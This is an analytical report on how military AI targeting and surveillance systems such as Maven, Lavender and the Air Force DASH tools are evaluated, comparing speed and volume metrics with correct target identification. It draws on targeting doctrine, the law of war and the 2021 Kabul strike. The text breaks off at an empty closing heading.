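# How military AI targeting and surveillance systems are evaluated: tactical performance and the correct identification of threats

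## How a target is found and confirmed, and what is measured at each step

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to look for targets and to watch people and places. Some programs mark vehicles and buildings in drone video. Others score people from their phone records, or merge many streams of intelligence into one map that officers use to choose targets. Most of these programs are decision-support systems, which gather, rank or recommend information for the people who, at least formally, decide on the use of force.

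Computer aids of this sort are decades old. The older ones run on fixed rules and return the same output for the same input, as Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang explained in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024). For example, a program might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. An engineer can check such a program by reading its rules. Newer systems derive their rules from large sets of data, and nobody can tell by reading the resulting model whether it will recognise a truck under a tree. Evaluators have to run it on cases with known answers and count the results, and much of the disagreement about these systems is over what to count.

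### One vehicle, from first glimpse to strike

Suppose a drone films a vehicle under some trees beside a road outside a town. Militaries call the sequence from this point through an attack and its aftermath the kill chain. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. American commanders follow the manual unless they judge that exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise.

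In the find step, a sensor picks up the vehicle. Detection is noticing that something is there. Classification is determining its type, such as a truck rather than a shed or a bus. Identification is establishing which truck it is and its status, for instance whether it carries rockets for an enemy battery or vegetables for a wholesaler. People often treat these three judgements as one, which causes a good deal of confusion about test results. The staff then keep the vehicle as a possible target, hand it to a slower planning process, continue looking, or drop it. They may also add it to the no-strike list, the register of things that international law or the force's own rules protect.

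To fix the vehicle, operators turn more sensors on it, determine its exact position and confirm what it is. This step should yield positive identification, which US rules of engagement have commonly defined as reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list means of identification in their passage on this standard but give no degree of certainty. A crew may recognise the vehicle by eye, detect its emissions, query it with a friend-or-foe system or use another physics-based technique. Nearly all of these methods help establish what an object physically is, so a lorry of a make that both the army and local hauliers drive could satisfy most of them and still belong to a haulier.

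The timing of identification depends on how the target arose. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during current operations, usually within the current 24-hour period, while deliberate targeting uses a list that staff prepared in advance. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, Italy holds that the force acquires positive identification during the execution phase, at the fix step, only in dynamic targeting (NATO, 2016). For a planned target, then, someone established the identity earlier, perhaps much earlier, and the crew confirms it on the day.

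Tracking means keeping the vehicle under observation. If the crew lose it behind a warehouse, they will probably have to fix it again, since the truck that comes out on the far side may be a different one.

In the target step, staff check the case for attacking the vehicle and decide whether to attack it. In target vetting, intelligence agencies examine whether the information about the target is accurate. For planned targets, the evidence is kept in an electronic target folder. In an example from Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, the folder holds the evidence that a building is an insurgent weapons cache and not a general store full of civilians. In validation, staff establish whether the target serves the commander's aims and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, with advice from military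 lawyers. The lawyers judge the target as it is recorded, so a vegetable lorry that an analyst has wrongly recorded as a rocket carrier can pass validation through no fault of theirs.

Vetting is therefore the review that bears most directly on misidentification, but US doctrine makes it optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible dual civilian and military use, because vetting every target would strain the intelligence agencies and take resources from the risky cases. An unfavourable result does not restrict the commander's authority to strike. Popular Science described vetting as a required step before the agencies approve a target, so the rule may have changed between manuals, or the magazine may have simplified it. Aftergood reported in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (2016) that the Pentagon's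 2016 standards for target development include a warning in bold type that a lack of due diligence can, in extreme cases, have negative strategic repercussions for the United States and its allies.

Before a strike, staff also estimate the harm it would do to civilians and their property. After the strike, an initial assessment confirms that the weapon hit and gives a rough estimate of the damage. A fuller assessment then covers battle damage, how well the munition worked and collateral damage, and recommends whether to attack again. It does not include a finding on whether the vehicle was what the folder recorded, though the collateral damage assessment may reveal a mistake. Strike records therefore mostly contain data on damage rather than on how often identifications were right.

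### Three kinds of system, by what comes out of them

Software can be used at almost any of these steps, and the label "AI" covers systems that differ in ways that matter for testing. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, want people to avoid the term in debates as far as possible and name the particular system they mean. Here, it is enough to sort systems roughly by their output.

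An object detector takes an image or a video frame and returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, began with this task because US drones in the Middle East were gathering more video than analysts could watch. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that the total exceeded four million hours by 2019. A detector can only distinguish the classes it has labels for. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and the author of a book on the project, described an early case in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). Microsoft had found subclasses too hard to distinguish, in a field where an object may cover as few as three pixels, and settled for two classes, people and vehicles. That model could have scored perfectly on its own test without helping anyone tell a fighter from a child. Manson added that the algorithms have since improved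 and that this case does not represent current ones.

Scoring tools work on records of behaviour. Skynet, a program of the US National Security Agency, reportedly used metadata from Pakistan's mobile phone network to find patterns in people's travel and contacts, and gave each person a score, which was high for suspected couriers of terrorist groups. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that it was probably only one part of how US agencies identified targets. Israel's Lavender also scores people. Wood and colleagues say it ranks them by inferred threat, using inputs that include call and messaging metadata, social media connections and frequent changes of residence. They also note that outsiders know about Lavender mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, and that Israel says a human operator must approve any lethal action. Lavender's companion, Gospel, evaluates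 structures such as buildings, bridges and tunnels.

These tools are harder to test than detectors. To score any system, an evaluator needs ground truth, the answer taken as correct. Two careful annotators will usually agree on whether a photograph shows a truck. But a man's phone records do not show whether he belongs to an armed group, so the "correct" answer is an intelligence judgement, and the test measures agreement with that judgement.

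Decision-support platforms build on the output of detectors and scoring tools. They combine data from many sources, show the result to staff, and may rank targets or propose weapons. Nadibaidze and colleagues sort these systems by whether they describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action, and one product can do all three. Wood and colleagues distinguish software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets. They point out that both can make the same mistake, but the consequences are graver when the output is a proposal to strike.

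The main American example is Maven Smart System, an interface Palantir built that grew out of Project Maven. It combines feeds including satellite imagery, drone video, infrared sensors and geolocation tags, and lets a commander view a whole battlefield on one screen. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe a display where yellow boxes mark potential targets, such as ships or bases, and blue boxes outline no-strike zones. On Democracy Now!, Manson compared it to a Google Earth for war, a map of white dots that carry elevation, coordinates, what is at the spot and whether it is friend or foe. The system also helps staff select targets and pair them with weapons. In March 2026, Manson reported that it had more than 25,000 accounts, in every US combatant command, and that there was a plan to make it a program of record, with steady funding from Congress, by the end of September. Other companies,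 including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, supply the recognition models inside it. A figure for "Maven's accuracy" could therefore refer to one of those models, to the platform's combined picture, or to what the staff decided after looking at it.

### How testers score a detector

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 pictures, each showing one vehicle, annotators have labelled 100 as military trucks. The software flags 120 pictures as military trucks, 90 of them correctly. A confusion matrix sets out the four possible outcomes.

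| | Labelled military truck | Labelled something else |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 true positives (TP) | 30 false positives (FP) |
| Not flagged | 10 false negatives (FN) | 870 true negatives (TN) |

All the common measures are ratios of these four numbers.

| Measure | Formula | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $(TP+TN)/(TP+TN+FP+FN)$ | 96% | Share of all pictures judged correctly |
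| Precision | $TP/(TP+FP)$ | 75% | Share of flags that are right |
| Recall | $TP/(TP+FN)$ | 90% | Share of real military trucks that the software flags |
| False positive rate | $FP/(FP+TN)$ | 3.3% | Share of other vehicles wrongly flagged |
| F1 | $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$ | 0.82 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |

The software is therefore 96 per cent accurate on these pictures, yet one in four of its flags is wrong. A program that never flagged anything would still reach 90 per cent accuracy here, with a recall of zero. The false positive rate is only 3.3 per cent, but it is the share of the 900 other vehicles that were wrongly flagged. A person about to act on a flag needs the precision, which falls as real targets become rarer among everything the system looks at. F1 gives a missed rocket carrier and a wrongly flagged bus equal weight, so ranking systems by F1 means choosing to treat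 the two errors as equally serious.

Detectors also have to put the box in the right place. Testers measure this with intersection-over-union, which is the area that the software's box and the annotator's box share, divided by the total area that the two cover.

$$IoU = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of union}}$$

The score ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A common rule counts a detection as correct only if it scores above 0.5, which is harder to achieve for small objects. If the software's box is one pixel off along the length of a truck 30 pixels long, the score is still about 0.94. The same error on an object three pixels across gives exactly 0.5, so the detection is not counted as correct.

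Average precision then sums up a detector's behaviour across all its confidence scores. The tester sorts the detections from most to least confident, goes down the list, and notes precision and recall after each one. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve, which in its simplest form is

$$AP = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

where $P_n$ and $R_n$ are precision and recall after the $n$th detection. Say an image holds two real trucks, and the software's list runs right, wrong, right. The first detection brings recall to 0.5 at a precision of 1. The third brings recall to 1 at a precision of two thirds. Average precision is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.67$, or about 0.83. With several classes testers usually report the mean over all of them, and a strong result on tanks can then cover for a weak one on ambulances. Calibration is a separate property: of all the detections to which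 the software gives a confidence of 0.8, about eight in ten should be right.

Much of this toolkit took its present form in civilian research contests. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) traces standardised testing in computer vision through several American military programmes and then two public competitions, PASCAL VOC (2005 to 2012) and ImageNet (2010 to 2017). The organisers of those competitions held the labels and treated them as the complete ground truth. For military users, the National Academies add that scores from development are valid for operations only if the training data represent the conditions in which the force will use the system.

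### What the law requires before an attack

None of the formulas measures whether a target is lawful. The main treaty text on that is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies to wars between states. Article 52 limits attacks to military objectives. An object qualifies only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A rocket carrier meets the first condition by its nature. A civilian lorry may meet it by its use while it carries shells to the front, and stop meeting it once it goes back to carrying vegetables, even though it may look the same in an image.

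Institutions also interpret the test differently. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff include objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, though they acknowledge that this is an American interpretation and that the term does not appear in the treaty definitions. The International Committee of the Red Cross rejects this interpretation. Two headquarters with the same image and intelligence could therefore disagree about whether a tanker lorry carrying oil that funds an enemy's war was correctly identified as a target.

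Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its targets are military objectives and are neither civilian nor specially protected. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that a target is not a military objective. Several states, including the United Kingdom, declared on ratifying that they take "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time. The article imposes a duty of conduct on people and sets no permitted error rate. Even a reliable rate of correct hits would not settle whether a force had complied, because a commander can verify carefully and still be wrong, or skip the checks and happen to be right.

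More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Russia, Ukraine and most members of NATO. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey are not, but most of the same rules bind them through customary law, which arises from the general practice of states and requires no signature. The Red Cross committee's 2005 study of customary law lists the definition of a military objective and the duty to verify targets as rules for civil wars as well as wars between states. The United States has disputed the study's method, but its Joint Chiefs of Staff use the treaty definition in their manual and require forces to call off an attack once it is apparent that the target is no longer lawful.

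### Performance and effectiveness

Military staffs use two kinds of measure to judge whether something worked. A measure of performance shows whether a task was done as specified, such as whether an analyst reviewed a frame within a minute or a bomb landed within three metres of the aimpoint. A measure of effectiveness shows whether the task brought the intended result, such as a drop in rocket fire on a town. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want staffs to settle on both kinds at the start, together with the commander's objectives. They also warn that a badly stated effect can produce a mission that strikes the chosen target on time without achieving the commander's objective.

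Target counts from two headquarters may not be comparable, because NATO defines a target more broadly than the United States does. The United States attached a reservation to *AJP-3.9*, NATO's doctrine for joint targeting, over this difference. For NATO, a target is any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use a capability to create a specific effect, including an effect on attitudes. The American definition covers only an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary.

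A misidentification may not show up in either the measures of performance or the measure of effectiveness. Suppose the vehicle under the trees was actually the vegetable lorry. The detector boxed it within a second, the staff approved it in ten minutes, and the bomb hit the aimpoint, so every measure of performance looks good. The measure of effectiveness, rocket fire on the town, hardly changes because it also depends on dozens of other strikes. The mistake goes unrecorded unless somebody later establishes what the vehicle was and counts the misidentification as a separate error.

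People who agree on these definitions still disagree about which measure should decide whether a system is good enough to use. A new platform with the same precision as the old one might double the number of real rocket carriers that a headquarters finds in a day, but it would then also double the number of lorries flagged by mistake. If human checks catch the same share of errors as before, twice as many lorry drivers will be killed.

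## The case for measuring speed and volume

Officers who judge these systems by speed and volume would point to the extra rocket carriers in that sum. Jesse Crifasi, a former targeting officer of the US Army's 82nd Airborne Division who now advises the defence industry, wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point that time is "the most compelling performance metric" for AI in targeting. Brigadier General John Cogbill, deputy director of operations at US Central Command, said that "shortening kill chains is universally good," according to the Ukrainian site Hvylya.

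### Why time might matter most

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove away before American forces could hit them, as Matthew Fecteau, a serving Army lieutenant colonel, recalled in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026). Correctly identifying a launcher an hour after it has left raises an analyst's recall score but does not help anyone hit it. Supporters of speed can therefore fairly argue that timing is part of accuracy, and that a headquarters should count the launchers it identifies while it can still hit them. Manson said on Democracy Now! that American staff told Ukrainian forces where a Russian mobile launcher was, and that the Ukrainians struck it 18 minutes later. This is one case, and to establish the general effect, a force would need to know how long launchers stay in place and how long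 each strike took to arrange, for the launchers that escaped as well as the ones it hit.

A launcher that escapes can fire again, so some argue that the side that decides faster loses fewer people. Manson reported that Project Maven's backers hoped AI would protect American and allied troops as well as civilians. The claim that faster decisions reduce losses is plausible but hard to test, because casualties also depend on air defences, force size, terrain and what the enemy does. Testing it would require casualty records from similar operations with and without the software, and neither Crifasi nor Fecteau offers any.

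The amount of data is a stronger argument. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Analysts have zero recall on images they never view, however careful they are. A mediocre detector improves on that, though it also raises some false alarms.

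Supporters also say that staff can spend the time they save on checking. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time assembling data and about 3 per cent analysing it. At that rate, an analyst who worked on a target for two hours would spend less than four minutes on analysis. If a platform cut the total to 45 minutes and left half of it for analysis, the analyst would have over 22 minutes.

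Whether this happens depends on what commanders do with the saved time, and some want more targets. The Army hopes that firing units will use Maven to make 1,000 decisions an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. If 20 people split those decisions equally, each working alone, they would have 72 seconds per decision. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but it gives no measurement of rigour. A useful record would show how many minutes staff spend on the evidence for each target, before and after they start using the software, and what share of the wrong nominations they reject. Fecteau thinks the time saved is the most important change AI has brought to targeting, but also worries that AI recommendations appear certain to be right, which encourages staff to agree.

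### Where the Maven figures come from

The best-known throughput figure is 80 targets an hour with Maven against 30 without it. *Measuring the Machines that Kill* (Van Roo, 2026) gives this as the rate of a senior targeting officer and cites Wikipedia's article on Project Maven. Van Roo worked in the Maven programme from 2018 to 2020 and runs a company that sells AI to the Pentagon, an interest he declares. That rate is 45 seconds a target instead of two minutes. Van Roo does not report what the officer did in that time, how hard the targets were or how many the officer rejected. A proper comparison would give several officers the same mix of cases with and without Maven, and measure their errors as well as their speed.

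The staffing figure has a clearer origin. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. With about 20 people, the corps's targeting cell matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise to learn how the Army had built the system. They left out details of its use because it was operational, so the study does not specify what "performance" meant or how often either cell picked the wrong target. Sensors and communications also changed in the two decades between the cells, so Maven probably does not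 account for the whole reduction in staff.

The figure describes the software of 2023 and 2024. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, repeated it in May 2025, and CSIS later called it the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity. Both were citing the original finding, so their statements shouldn't count as additional evidence for it.

Probasco also noted that General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged progress by targeting efficiency rather than software milestones. She recommended that leaders hold such teams to measures of effectiveness over measures of performance. Kurilla's approach was sensible because it let the developers change course. But targets per hour and staff per target are still measures of performance in the military sense, and they don't measure what the strikes achieved.

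Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) reports a newer claim from Whitworth that one fighting unit's targeting cell had cut the time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes. He was describing a single exercise and gave no exact times. Other figures cover different parts of the kill chain. Cogbill told C4ISRNET in 2024 that a "target pass" in the Scarlet Dragon exercises now took under a minute. That is apparently the digital hand-over of a target from one system to another, which is much less than the full process from detection to strike. Van Roo writes more broadly that targeting timelines fell from twelve hours to under a minute. Comparing these figures requires knowing where each measurement starts and ends.

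The largest claim comes from the 2026 Iran war, when the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS describes this as ten times what was possible before Maven, though Manson cautioned that AI was not solely responsible. A first-day total also depends on which aircraft and missiles are in position and how many targets staff had already prepared. Estimating Maven's contribution would require knowing which targets staff found or processed with it and how many the same force could have struck without it.

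Later strikes suggest that processing was not always the bottleneck. In Manson's book on Maven, an unnamed official at the geospatial agency says that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, those gains would raise 100 targets a day to 5,000. Yet the Trump administration's total after about a month of war was 11,000, or roughly 350 a day. Something other than Maven's capacity, perhaps the supply of targets or munitions, probably set the pace on most days, in which case more capacity would have added little.

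Palantir, which earns money from Maven, makes the boldest productivity claim. In a clip broadcast by Democracy Now!, its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war. For Iran, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. He said this made service members 50 times more productive than the adversary. His numbers imply a gain of at least 1,300 times over 2003, but they don't measure the adversary's productivity. They also cover prewar planning, which is a different job from that of the 2,000-person cell in Probasco's comparison. Palantir could support the claim with staff hours for a defined set of targets, including the hours of everyone who prepared the data and checked the result.

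### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published comparisons with a human baseline from a series of experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each round, which lasts about two weeks, software teams write tools for air battle managers, the crews who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets. The crews work through simulated combat with and without the tools. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit that hosts the experiments, explained in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that the baseline is needed because nobody can tell whether a new tool is an improvement without something to measure it against.

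Official accounts exist for all three rounds of 2025. Deb Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer, described the first in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025) and the third in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The U.S. Department of War described the second in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025).

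| Round | Task | Comparison | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Work out which actions against an entity are possible, permissible and desirable | Crews without tools, then with tools in similar scenarios | Average decision time fell sevenfold | Three times as many valid solutions; errors on par with humans |
| July 2025 | Choose the best available weapon system for an identified target | Human-only crews and crews with tools | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Accuracy on par with humans; one tool about 70% valid |
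| September 2025 | Draw up whole courses of action | Software output and human-made plans | Under 1 minute, against about 19 | Best tool 97% viable and valid; humans 48% |

The April crews faced similar but not identical scenarios in the two phases so that they couldn't rely on remembered answers, but some of the sevenfold gain could reflect an easier second scenario or an hour's extra practice. Four companies and a military coding team took part and had roughly a week to write code.

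The officers in charge gave figures for the July wargame that are hard to reconcile. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund said the machines were 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. That is 120 times faster, with about three times as many options. Perhaps Ohlund's speed figure included the time a person takes to read the options and choose, while Claude timed only the software, but neither explained the difference. An airman who took part recalled that the process took about ten minutes without the software.

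Claude also said that not all the options were viable. In his example, the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor even though cloud would have blocked its view. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* noted that the mistakes were subtle, unlike sending tanks on an air mission. Subtle mistakes are more dangerous than obvious ones because a tired officer is more likely to miss them.

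Volume makes such errors harder to catch. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 a problem. No crew will read 300 plans, so they depend on the software's ranking. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund said a single correction would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 6,000 solutions would include about 1,800 bad ones. The published results do not report how many bad solutions ranked near the top of the list, which is what matters to the crew.

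Supporters most often quote the September result, and much of its difference from the April and July results comes from how the round was designed. In April and July, the evaluators compared crews with and without tools, and the software made about as many errors as people did. In September, the headline comparison was between the best tool's plans and plans that people made. The 97 per cent figure is for one of the seven products, and Ohlund gave no average for the rest.

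The task was also much harder for the humans. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund said the organisers deliberately gave crews problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled warship, and an hour to solve them. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing, including spreadsheets of weapon statistics, and under pressure the humans often forgot or misremembered details. Because the experiment used unclassified data, the crews did not have their usual systems or figures. The winning company had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative guidance so that its software could process them. The humans' score of 48 per cent is therefore probably a poor guide to how an experienced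 crew would perform on familiar equipment, though war does sometimes present people with unfamiliar problems and little time.

Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations in September, an apparent improvement on July, but the simulation could not fully model weather, so staff announced effects such as closed airfields by hand. Announcing a closed airfield does not test whether a tool still sends infrared weapons into cloud. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

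In May 2026, the Air Force linked three functions, with tools from different companies passing results to one another. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that an air battle manager said a tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the software they completed five or six in that time. Ohlund reported early signs of faster decisions, though the analysis was still under way. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley's account of a later round, gives no figures for speed or validity.

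DASH is good evidence that software can draw up plans faster than people, often with no obvious loss of quality. It provides much less evidence about misidentification. In July the crews received targets that were already identified, and "valid" meant that the proposed weapon could do the job. A workable plan to bomb a misidentified target, such as the vegetable lorry, would therefore have counted as valid. The linked experiment of May 2026 could provide more evidence, because one of its tools identified and categorised entities. The organisers wrote the scenario, so they presumably know what each entity was and could publish an error rate for that step alone.

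### Errors per hour and errors per result

The main objection to measuring volume is that, at a given error rate, processing more targets produces more errors. If staff process $v$ targets an hour and get a share $e$ of them wrong, they make $v \times e$ errors an hour. The 2 per cent error rate used here is an assumption, since nobody has published the real one.

| Targets per hour | Errors per hour at 2% | Error rate that keeps errors at 0.6 per hour |
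|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 2% |
| 80 | 1.6 | 0.75% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.06% |

Going from 30 targets an hour to 80 at the same error rate adds one wrong target every hour. To avoid that increase, staff with the faster system would have to cut their error rate by more than half, to 0.75 per cent. The last row shows the Army's aspiration. It overstates the danger somewhat, because the 1,000 decisions include dismissals, and wrongly dismissing a target does not lead to a strike.

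Supporters reply that evaluators should count errors per military result, such as wrong targets struck for each launcher destroyed, rather than errors per hour. Suppose a commander has to destroy 240 targets. The work takes eight hours at 30 targets an hour and three hours at 80, and with a 2 per cent error rate either pace produces 4.8 errors. The faster pace harms no more civilians and gives the enemy's launchers five fewer hours to fire.

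I think this reply works only if the list stays the same length. If the headquarters uses the five hours it saved to process 400 more targets, it adds eight errors. The extra strikes may be worth making, but then somebody has to show what they achieved.

Speed could also lower the ratio of errors to launchers destroyed, because a faster staff can strike launchers before they leave. Suppose a slow staff approves 100 targets, two of them wrong, and half of the 98 real launchers have gone by the time the weapon arrives. It hits 49 launchers. A faster staff that reaches 90 per cent of them hits 88. If the two wrong targets are houses, both staffs hit them, so the faster staff makes two errors for 88 launchers destroyed rather than for 49. If they are lorries that drive off as often as launchers do, the slow staff misses half of those too, and the ratio is the same for both staffs. To settle whether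 speed helped, investigators would have to establish what each target was, including those that got away, and whether the strikes reduced enemy fire.

The other reply is that a slow staff at the end of a long shift may do much worse than the 2 per cent error rate the objection assumes for both staffs. At 30 targets an hour, tired people would match the faster system's 1.6 errors an hour if their error rate reached 5.3 per cent, and above that they would be more dangerous. Such a decline is believable because the September crews got barely half their plans right under stress, although planning and identification are different skills. The people using the faster system also get tired, so its error rate would not necessarily stay at 2 per cent.

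An experiment could test this by having staff work full shifts, with and without the software, on targets whose true identity the organisers know, and recording errors hour by hour. Van Roo proposes a related test that compares the quality of targeting with and without the software when both are given the same amount of time. He would also check whether the software's mistakes are correlated. Two tired officers will often make different mistakes, so one may catch the other's. But a model that misreads a certain kind of lorry may do so in every headquarters that uses it, and reviewers who see the same answer everywhere have little reason to doubt it.

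## The case for measuring correct identification first

Humanitarian lawyers, civilian-harm specialists and many testers would judge a system first by how often it leads to the right target. In their view, the value of speed and weapon accuracy depends on identification. A faster process can reach the right target before it leaves, but it also gives staff less time to notice that they have the wrong one. A more accurate weapon spares people near the right target, but after a misidentification it makes an innocent person's death more certain. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) point out in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* that a precision-guided munition does not protect civilians whom a force has mistaken for the enemy. The legal duty to verify targets also supports this view, because a commander cannot satisfy it by working quickly.

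Correct identification also matters for military reasons. A missile that hits a vegetable lorry cannot be used against the rocket carrier, whose crew can go on firing. Wes Bryant, a former special operations targeting specialist who later headed harm assessments at a Pentagon centre for protecting civilians, described forces that spend weeks following a man, kill him and then learn that he was an aid worker. In remarks that the Greek site zougla.gr reported, he counted the time, money and munitions as wasted. CNA's *From Aspiration to Action* (2024) adds that civilian deaths can prolong a conflict and help terrorist groups recruit. The effect on recruitment is much harder to measure than the waste, which is certain whenever the target is wrong.

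### The Kabul strike

Bryant's example resembles an American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, during the evacuation of Afghanistan. Days earlier, a suicide bombing at the airport had killed 13 American troops and more than 170 Afghan civilians (The Washington Times, 2021). A strike cell in Qatar was responsible for stopping further attacks. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that the cell misidentified Zemari Ahmadi as a potential threat and followed him as he drove around the city. He worked for an American humanitarian organisation, and his white Toyota Corolla reportedly stopped at its premises that day.

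People watched Ahmadi from the air for about eight hours, then struck the car in a courtyard. The strike killed him, two other men and seven children. The youngest, Hayat, was two, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC).

After the weapon hit the car in Kabul, the United States announced that it had stopped a suicide bomber. When it emerged that civilians had died, the Pentagon at first treated them as bystanders, and Michigan Public (2021) reported that it maintained for weeks that the mission had succeeded despite their deaths. Officials did not acknowledge until 17 September, 19 days after the strike, that it had killed no members of Islamic State. Until then, anyone counting misidentifications from official statements would have recorded the strike as a correct identification.

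Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike from outside the chain of command that planned it. His team interviewed 29 people, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021), and the full report is classified. He found no violation of law and blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that nobody noticed a child who was visible on the video two minutes before the launch.

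Said told reporters that he had spent weeks on the same data that the analysts had to digest in hours, according to Coffee or Die's *'Evidence of a Child' Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, had denied that anyone rushed the strike. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* recounts Said's conclusion that the short timeline made it difficult to do the careful analysis that would have caught the error. Still, eight hours is far longer than the 45 seconds per target in the best-known Maven figure. More time would probably have helped only if somebody had used it to look for signs that Ahmadi was harmless. Better cameras might also have helped. Marguiles (2025) notes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that the Air Force inspector general attributed the mistake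 partly to a lack of high-resolution video.

### How common the error is

The main estimate of how often civilians die in this way comes from CNA, a research organisation that works under contract for the US government. Its analysts first developed their method on friendly fire. They reconstructed each incident from investigation reports, combat system data and press accounts, and looked for recurring causes. From 2009 they did the same for civilian harm in Afghanistan during the war, adding information from civil society groups where they could get it. Over the years they examined about 2,000 incidents from several wars.

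Lewis and Ilachinski report that in about half the cases where American forces in Afghanistan killed civilians, the troops had mistaken the civilians for the enemy and attacked them. American forces had assumed that these deaths happened when troops attacked a valid target and hit people nearby.

Misidentifications of civilians can be divided into misperceptions and misassociations. In a misperception, a force mistakes civilians for a threat because of how they look or behave. One helicopter crew saw two figures digging in a road and suspected that they were planting a bomb. The crew didn't have to fire at once, so they moved to a different angle and saw that the figures were children. In a misassociation, the force attaches correct information about an enemy to the wrong person or vehicle, as when a drone crew loses sight of a fighter's truck and then follows someone else's by mistake.

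The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A smaller bomb protects people near a target, but not a family whose car is mistaken for one. Between 2006 and 2008 the forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian harm, but the number of incidents kept rising. The CNA analysts attributed this to the faulty assumption. After commanders changed their guidance to reflect the new analysis, harm fell by 20 per cent within a year. This is a before-and-after comparison in a changing war, so the new guidance may not explain the whole decline.

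"About half" is the share of civilian-harm incidents that involved misidentification. The share of all strikes that hit the wrong target could be far lower. If 30 strikes in 1,000 harm civilians and half of those are misidentifications, the force has misidentified its target in 1.5 per cent of strikes. If 300 in 1,000 harm civilians, the figure is 15 per cent. In both cases the true rate would be higher, because the data leave out strikes that hit the wrong building when it was empty and victims whom nobody reported.

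The figure also comes from a war against fighters without uniforms, and the balance between the two causes could be quite different in a war of tank columns. CNA (2024) has since drawn on more than 2,000 cases to prepare for large-scale combat. It lists four general failures behind civilian harm: breakdowns in communication and command, a poor understanding of the civilian environment, cognitive bias and false assumptions, and neglect of ways to reduce the harm. At Kabul, Said found at least two of these failures.

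### Whether caution costs soldiers' lives

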